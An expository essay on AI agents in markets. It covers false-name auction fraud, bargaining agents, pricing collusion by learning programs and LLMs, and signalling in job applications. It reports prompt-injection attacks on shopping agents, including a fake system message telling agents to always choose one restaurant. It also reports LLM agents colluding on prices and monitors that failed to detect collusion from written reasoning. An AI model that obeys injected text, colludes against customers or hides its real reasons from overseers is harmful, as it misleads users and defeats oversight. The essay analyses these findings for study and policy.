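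Suppose an auction sells two items and charges each winner the loss its bids cause the other bidders. One bidder values the pair at 10, and a rival bids 8 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. If the first bidder bids honestly under one name, it wins and pays 8, because the rival would otherwise have had 8. If it instead opens two accounts that each bid 9 for a different item, they win with a combined 18. If either account were removed, the other would still win its item, because 9 beats the rival's 8. Neither account causes anyone else a loss, so the bidder gets both items and pays nothing.

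| Bids | Total payment |
|---|---|
| One name: 10 for the pair | 8 |
| Two names: 5 for one item each | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Two names: 7 for one item each | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Two names: 9 for one item each | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara studied this problem in a 2004 paper with the phrase "new fraud in Internet auctions" in its title. The trick is risky if the bidder doesn't know the rival's bid. If the rival had bid 15, each account would have paid 15 − 9 = 6, or 12 in total for a pair worth 10 to the bidder. The items would also have gone to the person who valued them less. But *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers a stronger version, in which a bidder can withdraw some of the names after seeing the result.

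Many auctions are safe from false names. With a single item, a second bid from the same person can only raise the price. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2006) proved that extra names don't help under VCG if an additional item is worth less to the other bidders as a group the more items they already have. The rival in the example breaks this condition, since one item is worth nothing to the rival without the other. The danger is therefore greatest when bidders need combinations, such as matching radio frequencies or consecutive delivery slots.

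False names were a problem before AI agents, because anyone could open several email accounts. Copying an agent also makes the accounts easy to operate, and each copy can bid at its own times and build up its own history, which would make the fraud harder to spot. An auctioneer could check identities, but would have to tie each account to the principal who pays, because telling copies of an agent apart (a problem the law also faces) doesn't reveal who is behind them. Such checks cost money, slow down entry, require private data and shut out people without the right documents. They also can't stop two real people from each bidding 9 and sharing the savings.

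The alternative is a false-name-proof rule, under which a bidder never gains by using extra names. The simplest sells both items as one lot in a second-price auction. If one person offers 7 for the first item, another offers 7 for the second and a rival offers 8 for both, the rival wins the lot, and the items produce a value of 8 instead of 14. More elaborate rules lose less, but *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, no false-name-proof rule for *m* items can guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible value. That is two-thirds for two items and one-fifth for nine. These are worst cases, and the paper suggests that ordinary VCG may work well in some settings even when bidders use false names.

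A school authority rarely faces this choice, because it can check applications against a register of children. An AI representative can help Ana's family with her list, but she still counts as one pupil however many copies of it there are.

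## Buying, selling and bargaining through AI representatives

In auctions and matching systems, participants say once what they want, and the system calculates a result. In most buying and selling, though, people look around, ask questions and haggle, and they often stop because they have run out of time, not because they have found the best offer. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market help determine how people organise business. For example, a firm will employ its own cleaners if finding, bargaining with and checking up on outside ones is too much trouble.

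Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to reduce these transaction costs dramatically. Much of the cost is human labour spent learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them, and software may come to do all of this very cheaply. If checking one more bicycle listing takes the student half an hour, which they value at 8 euros, and saves 5 euros on average, the student stops looking. An agent that can check a listing for a few cents keeps looking until the expected saving is also only a few cents.

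AI agents may also change bargaining. In standard models, people settle because delay leaves them worse off. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent uses only computing power while it negotiates, so it can start early, run many negotiations at once and keep going for longer. Their example is an agent that begins in January 2026 to negotiate a holiday rental for the summer of 2027. This patience gives the agent an advantage over a person who wants to finish. If both sides have patient agents, the advantage disappears and deals may take longer. In double auctions, LLM traders have already lost much of the possible gain by holding out for a better price.

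None of this guarantees efficient markets. Many economists expected the internet to make prices for the same product converge, but they largely didn't. Firms that face better shoppers have more reason to make their prices hard to compare, for instance by splitting them into a low headline price and several fees. Messages that are easy to send can also cause congestion, because each sender ignores the time recipients spend reading them.

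An agent may also serve someone other than its user. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people take with them from site to site from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform provides for use on its own site. A platform's agent needs little setup and can draw on the platform's data, but it may steer customers towards whatever suits the platform. If the resale website takes 10% of every sale, it earns 30 euros when its agent buys the student a bicycle for 300 euros, but only 24 when the agent finds one for 240. The website could also slow down or block customers' own agents.

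a16z's *Welcome to the B2A Economy* gives some early evidence on where such agents look. It analyses 11,307 completed runs by consumer agents. Meta's agent, Muse, almost always started with Meta's own catalogue and took at most 50 options from it. When it also browsed the web, it looked at three product pages on average. This isn't proof of steering, since a company's own catalogue may simply be the quickest source, and a16z is a venture capital firm with a commercial interest in the subject. Still, three pages is a long way from the exhaustive search that the theory describes.

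### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI representatives with real people and real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco each talked for less than ten minutes with Claude, Anthropic's LLM, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat software, without a fixed bargaining procedure and without consulting the employees they represented.

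Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. People exchanged the goods afterwards in only one market, which was all-Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The other three markets averaged about 199 deals each, so there is no sign that the weaker agents reduced trade.

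The table gives Anthropic's estimates of how much difference a stronger agent made. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
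| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Anthropic estimated the effect on price by comparing sales of the same item across the four markets, so that a high price for an expensive item wouldn't be mistaken for good bargaining. One owner's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the owner and $38 when Haiku did. The estimates are less certain than those from a fully randomized trial because the agents chose whom to deal with. If Opus agents were better at finding promising partners, the figures may overstate the effect of haggling.

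Each price effect is about an eighth of the $20.05 average price. In the real market, the average person sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7, so having a stronger agent on every deal would have been worth around $14, not counting the extra deals. That is modest next to a $100 budget but could matter if the same proportion applied to rents or salaries.

The employees didn't seem to notice. They rated deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. They also ranked the bundles of goods they had bought and sold in the four markets, without knowing which models had been used. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku bundle, a split that chance could easily produce.

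Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents may not realise that they are worse off. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because a test with 28 people would probably miss a preference for the stronger agent's bundle even if two-thirds of all users had it. A person may also care more about getting the right snowboard than about paying $2 too much. The survey does show that a price gap can exist without obvious complaints, so an operator who waits for complaints may never find it.

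Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference to the price. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named much higher asking prices in their interviews. When Anthropic adjusted for this, the effect shrank to about $1 and was not distinguishable from zero. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one spent the week talking like a cowboy down on his luck, as its principal had requested. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompt their agents affects how well the agents perform.

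The ordinary rules of a classified-advertising market therefore still worked in this case when AI agents replaced people, though some of the gains moved to people with better agents. But the conditions were favorable. The participants were volunteers from one AI company, all the agents came from that company, and people would see their trading partners at work the next day. The weaker agents made only simulated deals, so nobody lost money through them. No seller was trying to trick the agents, and the experiment did not address who is legally bound by an agent's deal. The experiment also had no market in which the employees bargained for themselves, so we can't tell whether the agents made more or better deals than the employees would have.

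### What the agent knows about its principal

When one employee collected his purchases, he found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well, but nobody had told it about the snowboard he had.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), this kind of ignorance was the main problem. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes. The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as the employees did, where guessing would get 50%. That is closer to guessing than to full agreement, though Anthropic calls it surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

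With both rankings, Anthropic could separate two kinds of failure. An agent that wrongly believes its principal prefers thrillers to history might swap a history book for a thriller. This is a good trade by the agent's own ranking, and the loss comes entirely from what the agent didn't know. Another agent might have the right ranking but fail to persuade anybody to swap. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their principals, rather than because they traded badly. It then repeated each trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the earlier experiment, the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

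Shahidi and colleagues had predicted something similar. They expect losses from agents misunderstanding people to shrink as models improve, while losses from people failing to express what they want may persist. The book market fits this prediction but can't confirm it, because a better interviewer might have drawn out more in the same five minutes. The researchers also expect delegation to spread first where wants are simple. A person selling a home mostly cares about price and speed, whereas a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the light and many other things, so the same agent could represent sellers very well and buyers poorly.

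Two tests of shopping agents suggest that a few extra words from the principal can matter a lot. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University had eight LLMs choose between packets of coffee, according to Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*. The models had to request each detail, such as price or weight, separately. The table shows how often they chose the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight.

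| Instruction | Free inspection | $10 charge per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price for the weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and looking things up carried a charge, the models often did not look up the weight, so they could not compare the packets properly. The charge was artificial, and the working paper has not yet been peer reviewed. The pattern is plausible, though, since real agents also use time and computing power to look things up.

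a16z reports a comparable effect with two hairdryers. Agents picked the cheaper one in 91% of cases, but when the user mentioned fine or colour-treated hair, the more expensive one won slightly more than half the time.

These results are consistent with the finding that instructions mattered little in Anthropic's markets. Telling an agent to be tough adds nothing to its knowledge of what the principal wants, whereas telling it that the price per kilogram matters, or that the buyer's hair is fine, changes which purchase counts as a success. A principal with limited time should probably use it to describe the purchase rather than the negotiating style.

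People can also lose out when their agents have to share something. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on everyday tasks for simulated users, such as spending a common budget or placing a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents stalled as the teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. With a small rule change that made agents read their messages before placing a food order, more of the failed orders succeeded than when the researchers simply reran them.

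Using a single agent for everybody is reasonable when colleagues are ordering lunch. It is much less attractive for a sale, because the student would have to reveal the 300-euro limit to the agent that also bargains for the seller.

### Choosing among many sellers

Colleagues who trade books form a small market. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a larger one at Microsoft, in which agents for simulated customers deal with agents for simulated restaurants or contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and a purchase has to meet every requirement. The customer's gain is

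*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is what a suitable purchase is worth to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets all the requirements and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price. For a dish that usually costs $11, an agent that pays $12 at a suitable restaurant gains 22 − 12 = $10 for its customer. An agent that pays $9 at a restaurant without the live music the customer asked for loses the whole $9.

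Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. The agents did worse with a more realistic keyword search, but those using commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. That rule ignores extras, which the agents could ask about. This supports part of the Coasean case, since the agents' conversations uncovered useful information that the listings left out.

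Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, even though a longer list should help a shopper who compares the options. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses was not associated with better outcomes.

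Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill the agent's working memory and bring in poor offers early. Early poor offers are a problem because every model strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received. The researchers estimate that this tendency made a quick response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. A restaurant in such a market would do better to pay for faster software than for better ingredients, much as trading firms pay for faster connections to an exchange.

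The marketplace might remove some of this advantage by holding proposals for a minute and delivering them together, as a batch auction does with orders. Agents might then favour whichever proposal they read first, so the marketplace would also have to shuffle the proposals. Shuffling would spread the advantage of being read first evenly among sellers, but it wouldn't make the agents compare offers.

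Sellers can also tailor their descriptions to influence the agents. In one part of the experiment, simulated restaurants claimed invented awards, boasted of 50,000 satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at their competitors. Others tried prompt injection, hiding an instruction in text that an agent will read. One description contained a fake system message instructing customers' agents to always choose that restaurant. Bansal and colleagues report vulnerabilities across models. An invented award might also deceive a human diner, and rules against false advertising already cover it. The fake system message would only puzzle a human diner, so markets for people have had little need for a rule against it.

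These models are at least a year old, so the percentages are not a reliable forecast. a16z's more recent tests still found short lists and considerable overlap between agents. When one of four consumer agents picked a product, at least one of the others also picked it in 73% of cases. Agents may agree because the product is good, or because they all searched the same few pages. If they all searched the same pages, a seller missing from those pages could lose most of its customers at once, whatever it charges.

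### Who gets the better agent

AI representatives could also make bargaining more equal. Somebody who buys a home once a decade faces professionals who negotiate every day, and Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could give every user the bargaining power of a frequent trader. Good hagglers did better than bad ones long before AI. That gap should narrow if everyone had an equally good agent, but Anthropic's experiment can't show whether agents would narrow or widen it.

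An ordinary agent should be cheap or even free, because copying one costs so little. But if more computing power makes an agent perform better, its price may rise with the stakes of the deal. Providers may also offer a limited free version alongside a better one for subscribers. A landlord with two hundred flats would then have more reason to pay for the best agent than a tenant looking for one flat, and could spread the cost over two hundred leases.

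Competition between providers would help users with weak agents only if they could find out that their agents are weak. Anthropic could measure the difference because it ran the same market four times and assigned the models at random. In an ordinary market, the owner of the folding bicycle would have seen only the $38 price, with nothing to compare it to. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for benchmarks of agent performance, along with justified worries that developers will tune their agents to the tests. A marketplace has better data than any of its users because it can see what different agents got for similar goods. It could publish the comparison, but a marketplace that supplies its own agent may prefer not to.

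## Competition between sellers whose prices are set by AI

A student's agent can compare every bicycle lock on a website and still overpay if all the sellers charge too much. Competition usually protects buyers from this, because each seller gains by charging slightly less than the others. Suppose two online shops sell the same lock, which costs each of them 20 euros. If one asks 40 euros, the other can ask 39 and take most of the customers. The first shop then has a reason to ask 38, and the price falls towards 20, although both owners would prefer 40.

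This protection fails if there is only one shop, or if the owners form a cartel and agree to keep the price at 40. It can also fail through what economists call tacit collusion, in which prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement or message between sellers. An owner may leave the price alone if they expect the other shop to answer every cut with one of its own.

### When high prices can last

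Suppose each shop earns 10 a week while both charge the high price. A shop that undercuts the other earns 16 for one week. The other then responds, and competition leaves each with 4 a week from then on. Let *δ* be the weight a shop gives to next week's profit compared with this week's. It is below 1 because owners are impatient and the market might not last. Keeping the price high is worth

10 + 10*δ* + 10*δ*² + … = 10 / (1 − *δ*),

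and undercutting is worth

16 + 4*δ* + 4*δ*² + … = 16 + 4*δ* / (1 − *δ*).

The first sum is at least as large as the second when 10 ≥ 16 − 12*δ*. High prices can therefore last if *δ* is 0.5 or more. In general, *δ* must be at least the gain from undercutting (16 − 10) divided by the difference between the undercutting profit and the competitive profit (16 − 4).

More sellers make the condition harder to meet. In the textbook case, a seller that undercuts the others takes the whole market for a week, and after that competition leaves no seller with a profit. With *n* sellers, *δ* must be at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten.

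When the condition holds, high prices can last, but they don't have to. Two very patient shops could also compete every week, or settle on any of many prices in between. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses it to warn that if a game's threshold is 0.5 and two programs cooperate at a *δ* of 0.6, an experimenter may have learned something about the game rather than about the programs. Memory matters too, because a program that can't remember last week's prices can't punish a price cut.

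AI pricing can change three things in this calculation. The first is how quickly the other shop detects a price cut. If *δ* is 0.6, keeping the price high is worth 25. Undercutting is worth 22 if the other shop responds after one week, but 29.2 if it takes two. Software that checks prices every hour leaves a shop almost no time to profit from a cut.

A pricing program can also be more patient than a person. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's sales may care little about next year, whereas a program's designer or user can choose how much weight it gives the future. Using the same model may also help sellers coordinate. Sellers who can't talk have to guess which of many high prices the other has in mind, and copies of one model may make the same guess. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents in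 very simple markets, so they may overstate how easily real sellers' agents would coordinate.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether Q-learning programs would find such strategies by themselves. Each program kept a table of how much profit it expected from each price in each situation, where a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table had 3,375 entries. After each period, the program revised the entry for the price it had just charged:

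new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate in the next situation).

Here *α* is the speed of learning, and *δ* was 0.95. The programs at first chose prices at random, then gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimate. They started with no information about the market and no instruction to collude.

The usual measure of the result is the profit gain,

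*Δ* = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 when sellers together earn as much as a monopolist. Two programs reached between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on how they learned. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the gain was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. In older laboratory experiments, people often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in larger groups, but in some newer ones three or four people did about as well as the programs.

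High prices could mean only that the programs had learned badly. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by lowering its price from 1.78, which both had been charging, to about 1.54. Both then returned to the original price, usually within five to seven periods. The cut lowered the first program's discounted profits by 3–4% on average, which gave it an incentive not to undercut.

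The programs also competed when theory predicts they should. High prices in this market need a *δ* of about 0.4, and at 0.35 the profit gain fell to 0.16. Programs without memory also priced close to the competitive level. However, *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) found that simpler programs with no information about their rivals can settle on collusive prices without any strategy of punishment. Customers pay too much with or without punishment, but a remedy aimed at punishment would work only where punishment keeps prices high.

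The main objection to Calvano's result is that the programs learn slowly. In a typical setting, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is eight years if each period lasts five minutes. They began to raise prices much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. But a program's ability to coordinate depended heavily on its partner. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Rivals might also exploit a program while it was still learning.

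The market was also much simpler than a real one. When another seller entered and left at random, the gain fell below 0.60 and punishments became mild enough that many price cuts were profitable. Calvano and colleagues did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs, which would make it hard for a rival to tell whether a lower price was an attempt to undercut it or a response to lower costs.

### LLMs and the wording of their instructions

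LLMs don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next decision. In runs of only 300 periods, pairs of agents consistently ended with prices and profits above the competitive level.

The researchers compared two sets of instructions that both asked for the highest long-run profit. The first also told the agent to avoid anything that undermined profitability. The second mentioned risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the agent that a lower price usually sells more. Agents given the first wording charged clearly higher prices and earned close to the monopoly profit. The agents already knew that lower prices sell more, so the reminder gave them no new information. A shop owner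 could easily choose the first wording without thinking of collusion.

Efforts to avoid a price war seem to explain part of the difference. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price rose by 0.039 on average, in a market where the monopoly price was about 0.93 above cost. The effect is clear but small, and only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. Prices also stayed high when the two firms used different pricing agents, and when the researchers used GPT-5.2, a much newer model, so the result is less likely to depend on identical agents or an outdated model.

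People who design pricing software with AI advice may be open to the same influences. In a market experiment reported in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), participants built pricing rules on a dashboard. The researchers added features that included warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies and advice from an LLM, and most of these features raised market prices. Participants started with higher prices and designed more cooperative rules.

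### Agents told not to collude

An obvious response is to instruct agents to compete. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, tried this with a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The agents started near the competitive price of $1.47, below the monopoly price of $1.93.

| Instruction or treatment | Average price | Profit gain, with 95% margin |
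|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| Maximise profit, with a warning that behaviour and thoughts will be monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 ± 0.28 |
| Maximise profit, with changes inside the model | $1.49 | 0.01 ± 0.04 |

Prices rose when the researchers told the agents not to collude, but this is weak evidence that the agents colluded anyway. Their profit gain can't be distinguished from zero, whereas two sellers who both held their price at $1.90 would have earned almost the full monopoly profit. The agents' prices must therefore have varied widely or differed from each other. Customers paid more, apparently because the instruction made the agents worse at pricing. Riemer and colleagues report that such instructions worked better with GPT-5.4, so the failure may be limited to weaker models.

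The researchers changed the model's internal activity in ways that moved the profit gain from 0.01 to 0.78. Another model that read the agents' written reasoning estimated the likelihood of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and six other models also failed to track the change. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have missed the difference between competition and near-monopoly. In Fish's experiment, however, changing an agent's written plans changed its prices. Written reasoning can therefore influence an agent's prices without being a reliable record of why it chose them.

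Cartea, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality*, proved that such outcomes don't depend on one program or prompt. Their players learn as they play, remember a limited number of past periods and sometimes make mistakes. Take any feasible division of profits in which each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold them to. If the players are patient enough, remember enough and make few enough mistakes, they have some chance of learning strategies that produce that division. The theorem requires everyone to see all past moves and covers only certain games, including a standard model in which firms choose quantities. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, proved a result of this kind, known as a folk theorem, for a broader class of games and for several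 learning methods, including Q-learning.

Cartea and colleagues conclude that competition authorities are right to worry. The theorem shows that learning programs can reach tacit collusion, but it gives little indication of how often they will. "Some chance" may be very small, and the theorem covers outcomes close to competition as well as high prices.

### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field study is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, on German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. After adoption, margins rose at stations with local competitors, but not at those without. An early version of the study put the average rise at 9%.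 Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose by 28% if both had adopted the software, and hardly changed if only one had.

This pattern is hard to explain if the software only estimates demand better, because a station without competitors would benefit too. The pattern fits tacit collusion, as does the delay of about a year before margins began to rise. But the study can't show what the software was doing, and the researchers may have misidentified some of the stations that adopted it.

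A study of online shops by Leon Musolff found that repricing programs undercut each other step by step until one raised its price, which led the other to do the same. Fish and colleagues also cite 2026 research by Adams and co-authors that found markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That could reflect collusion, but a firm may also earn more because its software predicts demand well or charges different customers different prices.

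Trading algorithms may also collude in financial markets. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Chang, 2025) studied high-frequency traders in a European market for exchange-traded funds. Traders there can post offers anonymously, but some still revealed what kind of trader they were. In Chang's model, this helps fast firms recognise one another's outdated offers and avoid racing to trade on them. The behaviour fits a collusive equilibrium, but the evidence doesn't rule out every other explanation.

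Pricing software doesn't always raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports evidence that when programs set both prices and advertising bids, and searching takes customers a lot of time or effort, prices might be lower than under competition with fully informed customers, possibly because programs that keep advertising bids low also reduce sellers' costs. The field evidence therefore supports concern about local markets with few sellers much better than it supports a prediction that AI will raise prices everywhere.

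### Why cartel law has trouble with tacit collusion

American law prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. Both normally allow a firm to watch its rivals' prices and respond to them. If one petrol station silently copies the prices of the station across the road, customers may pay as much as under a cartel, but an investigator will find no promise, meeting or message.

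Courts have reasons to tolerate tacit collusion. Human sellers find it difficult, and a remedy is hard to write because a ban on responding to rivals' prices would also ban ordinary competition. Riemer and colleagues argue that AI undermines the first reason. If agents can reliably keep prices high, the law now tolerates something much more harmful than before. Defenders of current law can reply that a machine shouldn't face a stricter standard than a person who responds to the same prices. An opinion column in Mint argues that existing legal doctrine already covers collusion between AI agents, and may reach too far.

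Competition law applies without special difficulty when people agree to use pricing software to collude. Sellers of posters on Amazon's marketplace agreed to adopt particular pricing algorithms, and one of them, the retailer Trod, pleaded guilty to price fixing. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm, much as it is for an employee.

The RealPage case lies between an open agreement and independent pricing. In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software used competing landlords' private data to reduce competition. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competing landlords' private data to set current rents, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least twelve months old. These terms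 address shared information, but they would not stop two landlords' separate agents from reading public listings and learning not to undercut each other.

California went further with a law that took effect in January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bars firms from using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade and from coercing others into following its recommendations. It also makes it easier for a lawsuit to get past its first stage, because the plaintiff doesn't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law, signed in October 2025, covers only residential rents. Under it, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows rent recommendations from software that coordinates several landlords' data counts as having agreed not to compete.

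The European Union relies mainly on its general competition rules. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a travel-booking system whose operator had messaged agencies to announce a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it. Two shops that each instruct an LLM to maximise profit have received no such message, so they are likely to remain outside the rules in Europe, and probably also in California and New York, unless a court finds something it can treat as an agreement.

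### Changing the market or changing the agents

Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest, in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), studied how an online marketplace can make undercutting more attractive by showing more customers the sellers who cut their prices. Suppose the extra customers raise the undercutting shop's profit in the lock example from 16 to 28. High prices then last only if *δ* is at least (28 − 10) / (28 − 4), or 0.75. If the shop also keeps a favoured position afterwards, and so earns 7 a week instead of 4, the threshold rises to about 0.86.

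In theory, such rules can help customers even when sellers are extremely patient. But in simulations with Q-learning programs, the marketplace might need to consider sellers' past behaviour and treat them unequally for customers to benefit, because the programs could otherwise learn to take turns as the favoured seller. Unequal treatment, however, might make it hard for a new shop with a good price to displace the one already favoured.

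A regulator could instead slow down price changes. If both shops had to keep each price for two weeks, an undercutter would earn 16 in both weeks, and a *δ* of 0.6 would no longer support high prices. But Calvano and colleagues cite some theory and laboratory evidence suggesting that commitments to a price can also make coordination easier. Making it easier for new sellers to enter looks more reliable, because additional sellers reduced the profit gain in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. LLM bidders in *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* also coordinated in small auctions but competed as the number of bidders grew.

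Changing the agents would address the problem closer to its source. Riemer and colleagues altered the agents' internals and brought prices almost to the competitive level, with a smaller effect when only some sellers' agents were altered. But these changes require access to the model's internals, and a seller who earns more from high prices has no reason to ask for them. Rules about wording would be hard to write, because even phrases as harmless-looking as those in Fish's experiment affect prices. Riemer and colleagues therefore want agents to pass tests of the prices they actually set before firms may use them.

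Authorities can test pricing software in a way they can't test people. Calvano and colleagues note that authorities can demand a suspected firm's program, run it in a copy of the firm's market, cut a rival's price and watch how the program responds. To test an LLM agent this way, they would also need its prompt, its stored notes and the same version of the model.

A marketplace can reward price cuts without knowing which model each seller uses or what instructions the model was given. But the marketplace has to want low prices, and it may have little reason to if it earns a commission on every sale or sells goods itself. The remedy also works only where someone controls which sellers customers see, so it would do little to lower prices at two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road.

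## Applications, submissions and complaints that effort used to limit

Prices limit how much people buy, but many institutions charge nothing to those who want their attention. Employers read job applications for free, and public offices accept complaints from anybody. In Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter*, the economist Judd Kessler calls the labour market a "hidden market" because it doesn't rely on prices alone. A firm sorts through the candidates, sometimes 250 or more, and looks for the best one, rather than lowering the salary until only one applicant is left.

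Employers could accept applications without charging a fee because writing them took effort. This limited numbers, since few people had time to write to fifty employers. The effort applicants made also helped employers judge them. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described what economists now call a costly signal, an action that is informative because it is harder or more expensive for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. His main example was education. An employer can learn something from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier to complete.

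### When a fee can replace effort

Suppose an employer interviews everyone who sends a tailored application, and an interview is worth $25 to any applicant. Writing the application takes a suited applicant $10 worth of time and an unsuited one $40 worth, because the unsuited applicant first has to find out what the work involves. Only suited people apply, so the employer hardly needs to read the applications. If AI cuts both amounts to $1, everybody applies.

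A $20 entry fee doesn't help in this case, because both applicants would still gain $4. A $30 fee would keep both out. Effort separated the two because applying took more effort for one than for the other. A fee is the same for both, so it can separate them only if they expect different gains from applying.

Good interviews make applying worth more to suited applicants than to unsuited ones. Suppose applicants care only about the job, which is worth $200 to them, and interviewers hire 50% of suited applicants and 5% of unsuited ones. Applying is then worth an average of $100 to a suited applicant and $10 to an unsuited one.

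| Situation | Suited applicant's gain | Unsuited applicant's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand, interview worth $25 | $15 | −$15 |
| Written with AI, interview worth $25 | $24 | $24 |
| AI and a $20 fee, interview worth $25 | $4 | $4 |
| AI and a $20 fee, chances of 50% and 5% | $79 | −$11 |
| AI and a $20 fee, chances of 27.5% each | $34 | $34 |

In the last row, the interviewers can no longer tell the applicants apart, and the fee stops working. It would stop working well before that. With chance *p* of getting the job, someone applies if

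*p* × 200 > 1 + 20,

which holds for any chance above 10.5%. If unsuited applicants used AI to prepare for the interview and raised their chance to 15%, they would gain $9 on average and apply again. A fee can spare reviewers most of the bad applications, but only if they could have recognised them.

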